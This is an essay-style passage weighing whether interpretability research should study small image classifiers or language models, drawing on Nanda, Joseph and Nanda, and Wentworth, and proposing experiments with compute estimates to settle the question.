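In *200 COP in MI*, Nanda guesses that, other things being equal, extra effort should go to language models. He wants to understand the first AI systems that transform society well enough to help align them, and he thinks language models are far more likely to be a core part of those systems. He also notes that Inception, unlike a language model, takes continuous input, classifies instead of generating, and has neither attention heads nor residual connections. But he cautions that he specializes in language models, and he wants the field to pursue varied research. He is most interested in image research that shows whether different networks learn the same circuits and how much work would be wasted if developers moved to a new architecture.

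A different argument for image research is that future AI systems will handle images as well as text, so interpretability has to cover both. Joseph and Nanda (2024) made this argument in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. A commenter replied that mechanistic interpretability has yet to do anything useful with any kind of data, and that extending it to images won't fix that. The commenter compared the situation to fusion power, where many countries will eventually need plants but the obstacle today is that nobody has one that works.

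This is a strong reply to people who want to study images because images matter, but a much weaker one to the argument that small vision models cost less to study. If nobody has a working design, engineers should build prototypes wherever they can build the most, provided that the prototypes fail for the same reasons as the real thing.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, prefers image models for another reason. In *The Plan*, he writes that he is less interested in a network's internals than in the patterns in the world that the network has learned. If a researcher finds a relationship between "human" and "dog" inside a language model, it is a relationship between words, and how it bears on actual humans and dogs is a separate, complicated question. In an image generator, a link between the human and dog parts of an image relates more directly to where people and dogs are found. Wentworth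 thinks interpretability will eventually have to connect a network's internals to things in the world, because people who worry about dangerous AI care about what happens to actual humans.

A critic answered that interpretability is still at a much earlier stage. Researchers are trying to find out, for example, when networks become modular, or whether the learning coefficient of a network made of several circuits is the sum of the circuits' coefficients. The critic expects the answers to be much the same for any realistic data. This is an objection to Wentworth's reason for choosing images, but it supports using small vision models, because if the answers are the same everywhere, researchers may as well look for them where experiments are fastest.

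Wentworth's argument supports the case for studying small classifiers less than it may seem to, because it concerns image generators. A classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes can ignore most of what they show about the world. Another commenter on Joseph and Nanda's post argued that image models are much smaller than language models of comparable ability, and that working with images might break researchers' habit of looking only for concepts they already have words for. But that commenter also had generators and similar models in mind, and a classifier's labels reintroduce concepts that researchers already have words for. The case for small classifiers therefore depends mainly on whether the laws of training hold across different kinds of model.

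### Experiments that could decide it

The fairest test would be a prediction contest between two teams with equal processor time, one studying small image models and the other small language models. Each team would then predict how a change to the training data affects a larger language model, such as how much sooner it learns a rare pattern that has been given extra weight. Small language models are the right comparison because nobody proposes to study large models without preliminary experiments.

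PolyPythias already includes ten ordinary runs with 410 million weights. Training ten modified runs to step 5,000 would take about 890 A100-hours, or under five days on eight A100s. If the image team's predictions were as accurate as the other team's, the doubts about relevance would be much weaker. If they were no better than guessing "no effect", Nanda's advice would apply to basic research on training as well as to the study of particular circuits.

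A second experiment could show which differences matter. A researcher could train some networks for 25 passes over 50,000 ImageNet photographs and others for one pass over 1.25 million, so that both groups take the same number of steps. They could also compare training with and without class labels, convolution with attention, and augmented images with unaltered ones. Testing every combination of these four choices with 50 seeds each would take 800 runs, or about 13 hours at a minute per run. If features formed in the same order in all sixteen versions, that order would be a good candidate for a law that also holds for text. If the order changed only when the labels were removed, the researcher would know to use self-supervised image models in later experiments.

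Testing Wentworth's claim would require a different experiment. Researchers could use computer-generated scenes with known object positions, and train one model to generate pictures of the scenes and another to generate written descriptions of them. They would then try to read the positions from each model's activations, and to move an object by editing those activations. If Wentworth is right, both should be easier in the image model, even when the descriptions contain all the same facts as the pictures.
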